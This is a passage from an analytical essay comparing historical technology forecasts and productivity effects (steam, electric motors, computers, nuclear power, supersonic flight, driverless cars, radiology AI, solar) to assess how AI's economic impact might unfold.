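People have often predicted that new machines would create new social orders. In August 1858, engineers completed the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic. That year, Charles Briggs and Augustus Maverick wrote in *The Story of the Telegraph* that "it is impossible that old prejudices and hostilities should longer exist." They reasoned that nations able to exchange thoughts instantly would understand each other.

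The cable failed within weeks, but a lasting one opened in 1866, so the technical forecast was right. Governments then used the telegraph for their own purposes. In 1870 the Prussian leader Otto von Bismarck edited a telegram about a royal meeting to make it sound insulting and released it to the press, which helped start a war with France. The historian Stephen Kern argues that in July 1914 telegrams and telephone calls made the crisis move faster than diplomats could manage.

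Aviation inspired even greater hopes. Orville Wright recalled in 1917 that he and his brother had thought the airplane would make further wars practically impossible, because aerial scouts would see every army's movements and nobody could win by surprise. Scouts did see the armies, but generals responded with camouflage, trenches and fighter planes, and later sent bombers over cities.

Joseph Corn's history *The Winged Gospel* (1983) describes how Americans in the first half of the twentieth century expected aeroplanes to bring peace, equality and a plane for every family. In 1933 a federal official, Eugene Vidal, proposed a mass-produced aeroplane for about $700. American manufacturers sold some 35,000 private planes in 1946, but fewer than 4,000 in 1949. Flying your own plane remained expensive, difficult and dependent on the weather. Most people eventually flew as airline passengers, which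 greatly changed travel but did not create the society enthusiasts had described.

The internet was supposed to spread democracy. In 2000 President Clinton compared China's attempts to control it to nailing jelly to a wall. But China's government employed large numbers of censors and required companies to police their users. In 2013 Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that Chinese censors allowed a good deal of criticism of the state but removed posts that might bring people together in protest. Amodei recalls this disappointment in his essay, and it is one reason he doesn't expect AI to spread democracy by itself.

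In all three cases the device spread widely, and the forecasts failed at the later steps, where governments could respond. But these are famous failures, and a fair sample would include successes. In 1901 the novelist H. G. Wells predicted that fast transport would spread cities across the countryside by 2000, which largely happened. That change only required millions of families to choose more space, and few governments tried hard to stop them. Wells was less accurate about machines. For example, he thought submarines would probably suffocate their crews and accomplish little.

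An AI scenario is less plausible if powerful people would lose from the predicted change and could resist it. Cheaper medical advice is therefore a safer prediction than the end of dictatorship.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Scenarios can also affect the future they describe. Harro van Lente, Mads Borup and others in the sociology of expectations argue that a promise about a technology attracts money, staff and allies. Once enough people accept the promise, it becomes a requirement that researchers have to meet, and rivals feel they must work on the technology too.

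Moore's law worked partly in this way. From the 1990s, chip makers and their suppliers shared a roadmap that set out what each future generation of chips would need. A supplier could invest in expensive new equipment because it expected the rest of the industry to be ready for it. The trend was both a forecast and a plan, so its long success is weaker evidence that technology improves on schedule without a plan.

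AI companies order data centres years ahead because of what they expect AI to do, and the extra computing power helps make those expectations come true. Fisher and Severini add in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that belief in a coming transformation creates pressure to get there first. They trace this idea to computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that people would do whatever it took to build superintelligent machines because the winner would gain so much. Someone who doubts that AI will transform society may still have to join the race if competitors believe it will.

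The same process can work in reverse if revenue falls short of what investors expected. They may then stop paying for data centres, and AI capability could level off even though better systems were technically possible. Forecasters also have their own interests. Amodei himself notes that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about benefits.

A warning can lead people to prevent the harm it describes. By the end of 1999, governments and companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that might misread the year 2000. Little went wrong, and people still argue about whether the repairs worked or the danger was exaggerated. Countries that had spent much less also had few failures, which supports the view that the danger was exaggerated.

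*AI 2027* may also prove hard to judge, because its authors hope governments will act on its warning. If Congress restricts AI and no catastrophe follows, that alone won't show whether the forecast was wrong or the warning worked. In July 2026 the same authors published another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which they call the "least bad plan" they know of. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee that September, according to the AI Futures Project's website.

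Forecasters can reduce this problem by stating what they expect under different policies. Sarma and colleagues recommend such conditional forecasts, partly because officials can't tell from a bare probability whether their actions would change it. They compare AI scenarios to military planning, where officials prepare for a very damaging attack even if they think it unlikely. A scenario with a 5% chance of coming true can be worth preparing for, but that doesn't make it a better prediction.

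## Steam, electricity and computers: how large, how late, how lasting

Enthusiasts and sceptics both compare AI to earlier inventions, usually steam power, electricity or computers. Economic historians have estimated how much each added to growth, and when. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam contributed almost nothing to British growth before the 1830s, and even at its peak it added less than half a percentage point a year. Electricity and computers added more, and did so sooner after they were invented, though it still took decades.

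### How economists measure a technology's contribution

Growth accounting divides an economy's growth among its sources:

growth of output = capital's share × growth of capital + labour's share × growth of labour + growth of TFP

The shares are the fractions of national income that go to owners of capital and to workers. Economists measure every term except TFP growth, which they calculate as the remainder, so it also includes any errors in the other terms.

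To study one technology, economists treat its machines as a separate kind of capital. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) adds up two effects on output per worker. Workers have more of the machines to use, and the machines' services become cheaper to produce. Between 1850 and 1870, for example, stationary steam engines earned about 1.2% of British national income, while steam horsepower per worker grew by 5.2% a year. Multiplying these figures gives 0.06 percentage points of annual growth in output per worker. Cheaper steam power added another 0.06, for a total of 0.12.

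Any new technology starts with a tiny share of national income, so it can't raise growth much at first, however fast it spreads. Even if steam horsepower per worker had doubled in a single year in the 1850s, by this calculation steam would have added only about 1.2 percentage points to growth.

Crafts warns that the method doesn't measure how much slower growth would have been without the technology. Mill owners who couldn't buy steam engines would have spent some of the money on water wheels, so the economy might have lost less than steam's measured contribution. But the method leaves out spillovers, such as improvements in other industries that steam made possible, so the loss might have been greater.

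### Steam's late peak

The table shows Crafts' estimates of how much steam added to the annual growth of British output per worker, in percentage points.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

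Steam's effects came late because early engines were expensive to run. In 1830, a year of steam power still cost a Lancashire textile mill about £20 per horsepower, the same as in 1800, and water wheels supplied as much of Britain's power as steam did. In the journal version of *Steam as a general purpose technology*, Crafts (2004) concludes that steam realised its potential only after 1850, when engineers mastered high-pressure engines. These used less than half as much coal as Watt's design, and by 1870 the annual cost had fallen to £8 per horsepower.

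Britain's growth accounts imply that output per worker grew by about 1.15% a year between 1831 and 1873. Steam therefore supplied roughly a third of that growth at its peak, and much less before. Over the whole 150 years, steam raised output per worker by about 23%, nearly all of it after 1830.

The fall after 1870 came entirely from railways, because Britain had already built most of its main lines. Stationary engines contributed slightly more than before. Crafts finds the loss too small to explain a slowdown in British growth in the late nineteenth century, which some economists had blamed on the end of the steam boom.

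### Why replacing the steam engine gained so little

The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known explanation for such long delays in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which compares the slow effect of computers with that of electric motors in American factories. Thomas Edison's first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. In 1899 motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, and they took about two more decades to reach half.

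Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, uses engineers' reports from the period to trace what changed inside the factories:

1. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that ran along the ceilings, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines the workers were using, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.
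2. The first owners to electrify replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. They could now bring in power from a distant waterfall, but production went on as before.
3. In the 1890s some owners divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. They could switch off idle groups, which typically cut coal use by 20–25%. But fuel accounted for only 0.5–3% of production costs, so this saved at most 0.75% of the total.
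4. Owners then began to give every machine its own motor. They could arrange machines in the order of the work and move one without disturbing the rest. With no shafts overhead, cranes could carry heavy parts anywhere in the building. Manufacturers often reported 20–30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers.
5. New factories took full advantage of the change. Their roofs didn't have to support heavy shafts, so builders could make them lighter, and materials could flow through a single storey.

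Suppose a factory spends $100 a day, excluding materials, to make 100 parts, and $2 of this goes on coal. Using a quarter less coal cuts the cost of each part by 0.5%. If separate motors let the same workers and machines make 125 parts a day, the cost of each part falls by 20%.

The reported gains of 20–30% may be too high. They come from F. B. Crocker's summary of manufacturers' reports, and Crocker, a professor, had also co-founded a company that sold electric motors. Owners who were pleased with the results were probably more likely to report them. But even a quarter of the reported gains would far exceed the fuel savings.

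Much of the delay was rational, because an owner with a working steam-powered factory had little reason to scrap it, as David and Wright (1999) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*. Giving each machine its own motor was also expensive, because the separate motors needed five to seven times the total capacity of a single motor driving the same machines as a group. Electricity from power companies became much cheaper only after about 1914, and strong investment in the 1920s let many firms build new plants. Some factories never converted, and Devine mentions one in Maine, a shoe factory, that still used line shafts in 1962.

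When the gains came, they were large. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few isolated inventions.

Electricity was probably only part of that cause. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial workers' real hourly wages were 50–70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Higher wages gave employers a strong reason to use labour more efficiently. Ford's assembly-line methods were also spreading. If manufacturing made up about a quarter of the economy, its productivity surge added roughly 1.4 percentage points a year to national TFP growth, which is an upper limit on the direct contribution of factory electrification.

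### Computers and the productivity paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Others soon called this the productivity paradox. American companies had been buying computers for decades, yet productivity was growing much more slowly than in the 1950s and 1960s.

The Federal Reserve economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel used growth accounting to look for the missing effect. Crafts reports their estimates for American businesses outside farming, in percentage points a year. The estimates cover software and communications equipment as well as computers.

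| Source of growth in output per hour | 1974–1990 | 1991–1995 | 1996–2001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More information technology per worker | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| More efficient production of that technology | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Total from information technology | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1.79 |
| Everything else | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Growth in output per hour | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |

By this measure, information technology already accounted for half of productivity growth in the years when Solow couldn't find its effect in the statistics. It added almost twice as much to annual growth as steam had at its peak. Productivity growth was disappointing because its other sources had weakened. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) suggests that the real puzzle is why people expected so much from computers so soon.

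Computers raised output per hour by a total of about 31% from 1974 to 2001, more than steam did in 150 years. But this comparison favours computers, because American statisticians treat a faster computer at the same price as a price cut. Crafts estimates that their methods add almost 0.2 percentage points a year to the computer figures compared with older methods. Without that increase, the gain would be about 24%, close to steam's.

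The boom didn't last. In a 2013 update with David Byrne, Oliner and Sichel found that information technology's contribution to productivity growth fell from about 1.5 percentage points a year in 1995–2004 to about 0.6 in 2004–2012. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argues that computers changed a narrower part of life than electricity, engines and running water did. By his estimates, American total factor productivity grew by 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970, but only 1% a year during the internet boom of 1994–2004 and 0.4% a year over the following decade.

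| Technology | Early date | Wide use | Largest contribution to annual growth | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steam, Britain | Watt's patent, 1769 | Level with water power by 1830 | 0.38 points, 1850–1870 | 0.21 points, 1870–1910 |
| Electric motors, United States | First central power stations, early 1880s | Half of factory drive by about 1919 | At most about 1.4 points, 1919–1929 | Motors already supplied 78% of factory drive by 1929 |
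| Information technology, United States | First microprocessor, 1971 | About half of workers used a computer by the late 1990s | 1.8 points, 1996–2001 | About 0.6 points, 2004–2012 |

### The productivity J-curve

A new technology can also reduce measured productivity before raising it. A company that buys computers has to train staff, adapt software and redesign its procedures. National statisticians count the wages for this work as costs but miss much of the capital it creates. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) shows that official figures therefore understate productivity growth while companies build up this capital and overstate it once the capital pays off. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like a letter J.

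Suppose a company has 100 workers, each of whom makes one unit of output a year. For two years, the company has ten of them redesign its procedures instead, and this work is worth the 10 units a year they would otherwise have made. In the third year, the ten return to production and the new procedures raise total output to 115 units.

| Year | Workers making products | Measured output | Output including the redesign |
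| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 115 | 115 |

Output per worker stayed flat and then rose by 15%, but official figures would show it falling by 10% and then rising by 28%. Even the 15% overstates the improvement in efficiency, because the company invested 20 units to get it. If investments normally earn 10% a year, 2 of the 15 extra units are just the ordinary return on those 20 units.

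Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that counting hidden investment in research, software and hardware would raise the level of American total factor productivity by 11.3% at the end of 2004 and 15.9% at the end of 2017. They infer much of this investment from companies' stock-market values, so an overpriced market would lead them to overestimate it.

The correction explains little of the slowdown after the internet boom. Syverson (2022), in a talk also called *The Productivity J-Curve*, reports that productivity growth fell after 2004 in 27 of 32 OECD countries. In the United States it fell from about 2.8% a year to about 1.3% over the following decade. The gap between adjusted and official TFP widened by only 0.3 points a year between 2004 and 2017. The correction also raises growth before 2004, so hidden investment accounts for less than a fifth of the fall.

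A fall in productivity can be the start of a J-curve, but productivity falls in the same way when a company wastes money on a useless technology. Predicting a boom therefore requires separate evidence that companies are building something valuable.

### What GDP misses

GDP also omits many of the benefits that reach households. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) gives the example of airlines that let customers book by telephone at any hour, which benefited travellers without a matching rise in real output. David expects such omissions to be especially common early in a technology's life, when companies use it mainly to offer new or better products.

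The benefits missing from GDP can be enormous. In the 1990s William Nordhaus measured the price of light rather than the prices of candles, lamps and fuel. He found that conventional methods had overstated the rise in the price of light between 1800 and 1992 by a factor of roughly a thousand. GDP also barely reflects improvements in health. About 100 of every 1,000 American babies died before their first birthday in 1915, compared with 29 in 1950.

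GDP also leaves out many harms. Steam-powered cities were filthy and coal smoke shortened lives, but the doctors and laundries that dealt with the consequences added to GDP.

These omissions don't necessarily mean that computers did more than electricity. Gordon points out that statisticians missed a great deal in earlier periods too, including the benefits of refrigerators and clean water. Poor measurement can explain a slowdown only if statisticians began to miss more than before.

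### Why growth stayed near 2%

American growth rose much less when these technologies spread than one might expect if they were so important. The growth rates below come from the economist Angus Maddison's historical estimates up to 2000 and from official figures after that.

| Period | Annual growth of US output per head |
| --- | --- |
| 1870–1900 | 1.7% |
| 1900–1929 | 1.8% |
| 1929–1950 | 1.6% |
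| 1950–1973 | 2.5% |
| 1973–2000 | 2.0% |
| 2000–2019 | 1.2% |

One interpretation is that each technology raised the level of output but not its long-run growth rate, and that most growth came from something steadier, such as better education and many small improvements. AI would then probably raise only the level of output too. A rival interpretation is that growth would have faded without a stream of major technologies, and AI might only replace the declining contribution of computers.

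Under both readings, each technology can have a level effect. Suppose a new technology adds 0.25 points to annual growth in its first twenty years, 0.5 in the next twenty and 0.25 in the twenty after that, then nothing more. It raises output by about 22%, close to the figure for steam. If a technology with the same effect arrives every twenty years, together they add a constant 1 point a year, and the trend looks steady. If the arrivals stop, the contribution falls to 0.75 points over the next twenty years, then to 0.25, then to zero.

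The readings therefore differ about what growth would be without new technologies of this size. One way to test them is to look at periods between major technologies. Crafts' work on the late nineteenth century, when steam's contribution was falling and electricity had barely begun, gives little support to the second reading. *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2004) also finds that technological change explains the whole acceleration in British output per worker. Steam's part was small, so many lesser inventions together must have contributed more.

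The American record after the 1960s fits the second reading better. David reports that TFP, adjusted for the quality of workers and machines, grew by about 1.4% a year from 1890 to 1966 but by only 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989. The slowdown came after factories had finished electrifying and before computers made a large difference. High oil prices and inflation also hurt productivity in the 1970s, but David notes that its growth remained weak long after they had passed.

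Output per head nevertheless kept growing by about 2% a year between 1966 and 1989. A major reason is that the share of Americans with a job rose from about 37% to 48%, as women joined the workforce and the baby-boom generation grew up. That increase alone would have raised output per head by about 1.1% a year. An increase that large can't happen again, and growth has been well below 2% since 2000.

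The steady trend shows that steam, electricity and computers could transform work and daily life without producing anything close to explosive growth. But it doesn't show that some force pulls growth back to 2%, because different things kept growth there at different times.

### Whether AI will follow the same timetable

The delays seem to be shrinking, but three cases are weak evidence of a trend, and the starting dates are debatable. Steam's contribution peaked 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent, the factory boom began about 40 years after the first power stations, and the computer boom came 25 years after the microprocessor. If we count from the first commercial computers in 1951, however, the computer boom took about 45 years to arrive, at least as long as the factory boom.

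AI has a clear advantage over earlier technologies because most office workers already have a computer and an internet connection, so their employers don't have to wait for anyone to build the equivalent of a power grid. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* notes that many measures of AI investment, performance and adoption double every few months, and concludes that the resulting change could be very rapid. But it also says that productivity gains come only after businesses adapt their operations, and traces much of the 1990s gain to investments from the 1970s and 1980s.

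Critics made a similar objection when David compared computers with electric motors, arguing that computers were spreading much faster. David replied that they should have measured the motors attached to individual machines. These motors' share of factory power grew by 26.2% a year between 1899 and 1914, almost exactly as fast as computers' share of the services of business equipment grew between 1979 and 1997.

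The same distinction matters for AI. A company where a chatbot drafts the usual report, which then goes through the usual five approvals, is like a factory that replaced its steam engine but kept the shafts. The larger gains may come when companies rearrange the work, perhaps by dropping most of the approvals or the report itself. David describes companies in the 1980s that used their new personal computers largely as terminals for their old mainframes, because this required the least reorganisation.

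Reorganisation could be faster with AI than it was with electricity, because AI may help managers plan new ways of working. Some businesses, such as law firms, also have no heavy machinery to scrap. New companies can organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from older rivals that haven't changed.

Rapid improvement in AI could also cause delays, because a manager who expects a much better model in six months has a reason to put off an expensive redesign. David makes the related point that constant software upgrades kept users from settling into efficient routines.

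Heavy spending on AI is not yet evidence of a productivity boom. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) calculates that AI investment raised American GDP at an annual rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025, which it says seems to rule out the lowest forecasts of AI's effect. That inference confuses investment in AI with the productivity gains from using it, which are the subject of Acemoglu's low forecast. A new data centre counts towards GDP when a company builds it, even if nobody ever uses it. With Britain's railways, the benefit from construction was already near its peak between 1830 and 1850, but most of the efficiency gain came in the following twenty years.

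The comparison with steam, motors and computers is most useful if AI remains a tool that people work with, because each of those technologies took over some tasks and left people with many others. The White House analysis sets aside AI that could do everything people do. It cites a 2001 calculation by Robin Hanson in which such machines lead to growth of 45% a year, a figure that growth accounts of past technologies can't test.

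## Technologies that stalled, and technologies that beat their forecasts

Steam, electricity and computers took decades to produce large benefits, but all three spread through the whole economy. Other technologies looked just as promising and then stopped spreading or improving, while a few grew many times faster than the best-known forecasts. The reasons these trends ended or continued give some idea of what could stop AI.

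### Nuclear power

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, made the best-known forecast about nuclear power when he told a meeting of science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". He gave no number. Defenders of the industry later claimed that he was hinting at fusion, which was still a secret programme. *Too Cheap to Meter*, a history of the phrase by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, finds no evidence of this in his papers. When reporters asked him a few days later about power from "atomic piles", the fission reactors of the time, he repeated the forecast.

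Strauss had also said he was speaking for himself, and power companies disowned the phrase. The president of a Cleveland utility called it a myth because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. Even if fuel were free, people would still pay for the power stations and wires.

The official forecasts came twenty years later and were far more careful. According to Goodman and Krymm's *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, the AEC expected in December 1974 that the United States would have 850 to 1,400 gigawatts (GW) of nuclear capacity in 2000, and the world 2,450 to 3,950 GW. Goodman and Krymm's own main estimate for the world was 3,600 GW. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, counted 351 GW at the end of 2000, about a tenth of their estimate. The Energy Information Administration's figures for American nuclear output that year imply a capacity of about 96 GW,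 about a ninth of the AEC's lowest estimate for the country.

Goodman and Krymm assumed that growth in world nuclear capacity would slow from 29% a year between 1965 and 1975 to 16% a year afterwards. But forecasters had long expected electricity use to keep growing by 7–8% a year, as it had since the war. Goodman and Krymm expected nuclear power to make up close to 40% of the world's generating capacity in 2000, which implies a total of about 9,000 GW. The actual total was roughly 3,400 GW, and the nuclear share was about 10%. Their nuclear forecast was ten times too high because the implied total was 2.6 times too high and the nuclear share four times too high.

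Higher energy prices after the 1973 oil crisis slowed growth in demand. High interest rates hurt nuclear power most, because a utility pays for a reactor years before it sells any electricity. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* describes utilities that faced tougher loan terms and had begun to doubt that demand would keep growing. In March 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission (1974) counted 44 licensed reactors, 54 under construction and 109 on order. Utilities later cancelled most of the orders. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to stricter rules, which made the remaining plants slower and more expensive to build.

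Goodman and Krymm had listed most of these obstacles, including finance, licensing and public opposition, but said several couldn't yet be quantified. They also calculated what would happen if cost were the only consideration, and suggested France and Japan might come close to that case. France did, and by 2000 it got about three-quarters of its electricity from reactors. Other countries therefore can't have stopped because of a physical limit.

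Nuclear power has levelled off since then but hasn't collapsed. World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* gives a world capacity of 400 GW at the end of 2025, only 14% more than in 2000. The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* puts it at 420 GW. Operators also kept getting better at running reactors after construction slowed. American plants produced 31% more electricity in 2000 than in 1990, with eight fewer reactors. World Nuclear News' *Fresh record set for nuclear generation in 2025* reports the highest world output yet.

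### Supersonic airliners

Airliner speeds tripled between 1936 and 1958, from about 200 miles an hour for the propeller-driven DC-3 to about 600 for the Boeing 707. Another tripling would have meant 1,800 miles an hour, close to the speed Boeing planned for its supersonic airliner. According to FlightGlobal, forecasts presented at an airline conference in 1967 put the market at 1,250 supersonic aircraft between 1972 and 1978. Boeing was so sure supersonic aircraft would take over passenger travel that it made its new 747 wide enough to carry two shipping containers side by side, so airlines could use it for freight.

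Britain and France built 16 Concordes and sold nine, all to their own state airlines, according to the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft* (1980). Congress stopped funding the American project in 1971, and the Soviet Tu-144 was in service only briefly. Concorde retired in 2003, and passengers in 2026 fly no faster than they did in a 707.

Supersonic flight was possible but expensive. An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves, which add drag, so it burns much more fuel per passenger. An early British study put the operating cost of a supersonic flight from New York to London at five times that of existing jets. The shock waves also reach the ground as a loud boom. After public reaction to tests, Boeing concluded that its aircraft would have to stay below the speed of sound over land, which removed about a third of the trips in the original market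 estimates.

If a supersonic ticket costs $1,000 more than a subsonic one and saves three and a half hours, only passengers who value their time at more than $286 an hour should buy it, and most people would rather keep the money. *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft* forecast that air passenger traffic would quadruple over the following thirty years, and it roughly did, because wide-bodied jets made flying cheaper. The same study estimated that a successful second-generation supersonic airliner might sell 400 aircraft by 2010, but nobody built one.

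Some of these obstacles may be temporary. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, and in 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban.

### Astronauts after Apollo

The first satellite went up in 1957, and twelve years later two men walked on the Moon. Two months later, the Space Task Group's *The Post-Apollo Space Program* (1969), a report to President Nixon, found that a crewed mission to Mars could leave as early as 1981. It also described an orbiting base for 50 to 100 people. Time's *The Moon Next Mars and Beyond* reported that the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun thought Americans could land on Mars by 1982 if they showed the same energy and dedication that took them to the Moon.

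After December 1972, nobody travelled beyond low Earth orbit until four astronauts flew around the Moon in 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *Back to moon* (2026). NASA (2026) plans a Moon landing for 2028, and a crewed flight to Mars is further off.

The engineers behind these forecasts extrapolated from improvements in rockets, but politicians had begun to cut spending before anyone made the forecasts. NASA's budget had peaked at almost $6 billion a year, with 420,000 people working on its programmes. By the time of the Task Group's report, the figures had fallen to about $4 billion and 190,000. The most ambitious plan the group considered affordable, with a Mars launch in the mid-1980s, needed $8–10 billion a year by 1980.

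The Task Group understood that public frustration over Soviet achievements had helped win support for the Moon programme in 1961, and that this frustration had gone because the Americans had won. *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a history of the Apollo missions, describes the new administration as keen to save money and in no hurry to take a position on space. The group's hopes for weather, navigation and communications satellites did much better, because these had paying customers or obvious uses on Earth.

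### The automation scare of the 1960s

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) wrote to President Johnson that computers and self-regulating machines were creating an economy that needed less and less human labour. The committee called this "cybernation" and wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income. Dissent's *The Triple Revolution* names the civil rights leader Bayard Rustin and the writer Michael Harrington among the signers. The economist Robert Theobald, who helped draft the statement, argued in *Cybernation and Human Rights* (1964) that a few people at computers could control whole systems of machines, and that these machines could almost repair themselves.

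The statement set no date by which work would run out, so nobody can score it precisely. It reflected real trends, since productivity had grown faster after the war than before it and unemployment had stayed above 5% for several years. But unemployment was already falling. It was about 5.0% in August 1964, when Johnson signed a law creating a commission on automation, and 3.8% when the commission reported in February 1966 (Conversable Economist, 2014).

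The commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), found that output per hour in the private economy had grown by about 3.2% a year since 1947, up from 2% over the previous decades. This was a clear acceleration, but enough spending could absorb it. In the commission's view, technology eliminated particular jobs, but unemployment stayed high only if total demand grew too slowly to create others. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books objected that economists had been teaching this for decades, and was more surprised by what the commission left out.

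The commission was right about the following decades. The number of Americans with jobs rose from about 69 million in 1964 to about 157 million in 2019. The commission was also lucky in its timing, because a large tax cut and then the Vietnam War raised demand while it was writing. Some people still did badly. The share of men aged 25 to 54 with a job fell from about 94% to 86% over the same period, although automation was only one of several causes.

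The commission's argument works if displaced workers can move to tasks that machines can't yet do. Computers in the 1960s left plenty of these tasks. If AI could learn the new jobs as quickly as people do, workers would lose this option, so the failure of the 1964 warning is weak evidence against a similar warning about much more capable machines.

### Driverless cars

In 2004 the US military research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across about 150 miles of desert, and the best entry covered about seven. The next year five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. This progress encouraged confident forecasts. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience driverless cars within five years. In 2016 John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that driverless cars would provide most of Lyft's rides by 2021. In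 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

Brin's forecast was about three years too early. Waymo, which began as Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. The other two forecasts failed badly. Tesla began selling robotaxi rides only in June 2025, in Austin, with an employee in the front passenger seat.

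Driverless cars have nevertheless arrived, and anyone who had written them off in 2021 would have mistaken a delay for a plateau. Early in 2026 Waymo reported 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, eight times as many as in May 2024. At that rate it would provide about 21 million rides a year, equal to 2.5% of the 828 million Lyft provided in 2024.

One reason for the delay is that fatal crashes are rare, so a company needs an enormous amount of driving to show that its cars cause fewer of them. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND worked out how much in 2016. American drivers then had 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. If a fleet were exactly as dangerous, its chance of driving n hundred million miles without one would be

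e^(−1.09n)

If a company's self-driving cars were only as safe as human drivers, they would have a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. The company would therefore need that many miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars were safer. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than twelve years to drive that far.

Developers can also learn from minor crashes and simulations, so they don't have to wait that long. But a single accident can stop a company. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another vehicle had hit her. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis the following year.

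### Radiologists

The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in November 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. He had good reason to expect fast progress, because the best program's error rate on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, had fallen from 26% in 2011 to under 4% in 2015.

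Demand for radiologists rose instead. The writer Deena Mousa reported in 2025 that American training programmes were offering a record 1,208 radiology places and that vacancy rates were the highest ever. By then, American regulators had authorised more than 900 AI-enabled devices for radiology. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had meant only image reading, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

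Even an AI that read images perfectly would leave radiologists with most of their work. One study that Mousa cites followed radiologists in three hospitals and found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest advising other doctors, overseeing scans, teaching and talking to patients. If AI took over all the interpretation and nothing else changed, a hospital with 100 radiologists would still need 64. If faster results then led doctors to order 56% more scans, with other work rising in proportion, it would need all 100 again.

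Many of the tools also recognise only one or a few conditions, and they can do worse on images from a hospital they weren't trained on. Someone has to be legally responsible for the diagnosis. More general models may reduce the first two problems. Hinton's ten-year limit passed in November 2026 with radiologists still reading scans, but AI could outperform them, as he predicted, well before it would make sense to stop training new ones, as he advised.

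### Solar panels and mobile phones

Forecasts can also be too low, as they were for solar power. In 2009, when the world had 23 GW of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency projected 244 GW by 2030. *The Economist* pointed out in 2024 that the world had passed this figure in 2016. By the end of 2024 capacity was about 2,200 GW, nine times the projection for 2030.

The agency had assumed average growth of 12% a year, although solar capacity had grown by nearly 40% a year over the previous decade. Its defenders say the projection showed what would happen if governments added no new policies, and was never a forecast. The defense is partly fair, because subsidies in Germany and elsewhere paid for much of the early growth. But it doesn't excuse other forecasters who underestimated how fast costs would fall.

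In *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (2022), Rupert Way and three colleagues collected 2,905 projections from large energy models of how fast solar costs would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected decline was 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year, which adds up to an 80% drop over ten years, compared with 23% at the average projected rate. Many of the models included limits on how cheap solar could become or how fast it could grow, and solar passed those limits.

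Extending the trend would have worked well for solar but very badly for nuclear power, so it is not a reliable rule for forecasters. If solar had kept growing at its 2000–2009 pace, capacity would have reached about 3,000 GW by 2024, compared with the actual 2,200. Extending nuclear power's growth in the same way in 1975 would have given a forecast of more than 50,000 GW by 2000, about 150 times the actual capacity.

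In the early 1980s, the consultancy McKinsey reportedly told the telephone company AT&T to expect 900,000 mobile phone users by 2000. The United States had about 109 million that year. American subscriptions had passed 900,000 in 1987, and AT&T later paid more than $11 billion for a mobile phone company it might have built itself. Most readers learned the story from a 1999 article in *The Economist*. The 900,000 figure deserves some caution because versions differ on whether it covered the United States or the whole world.

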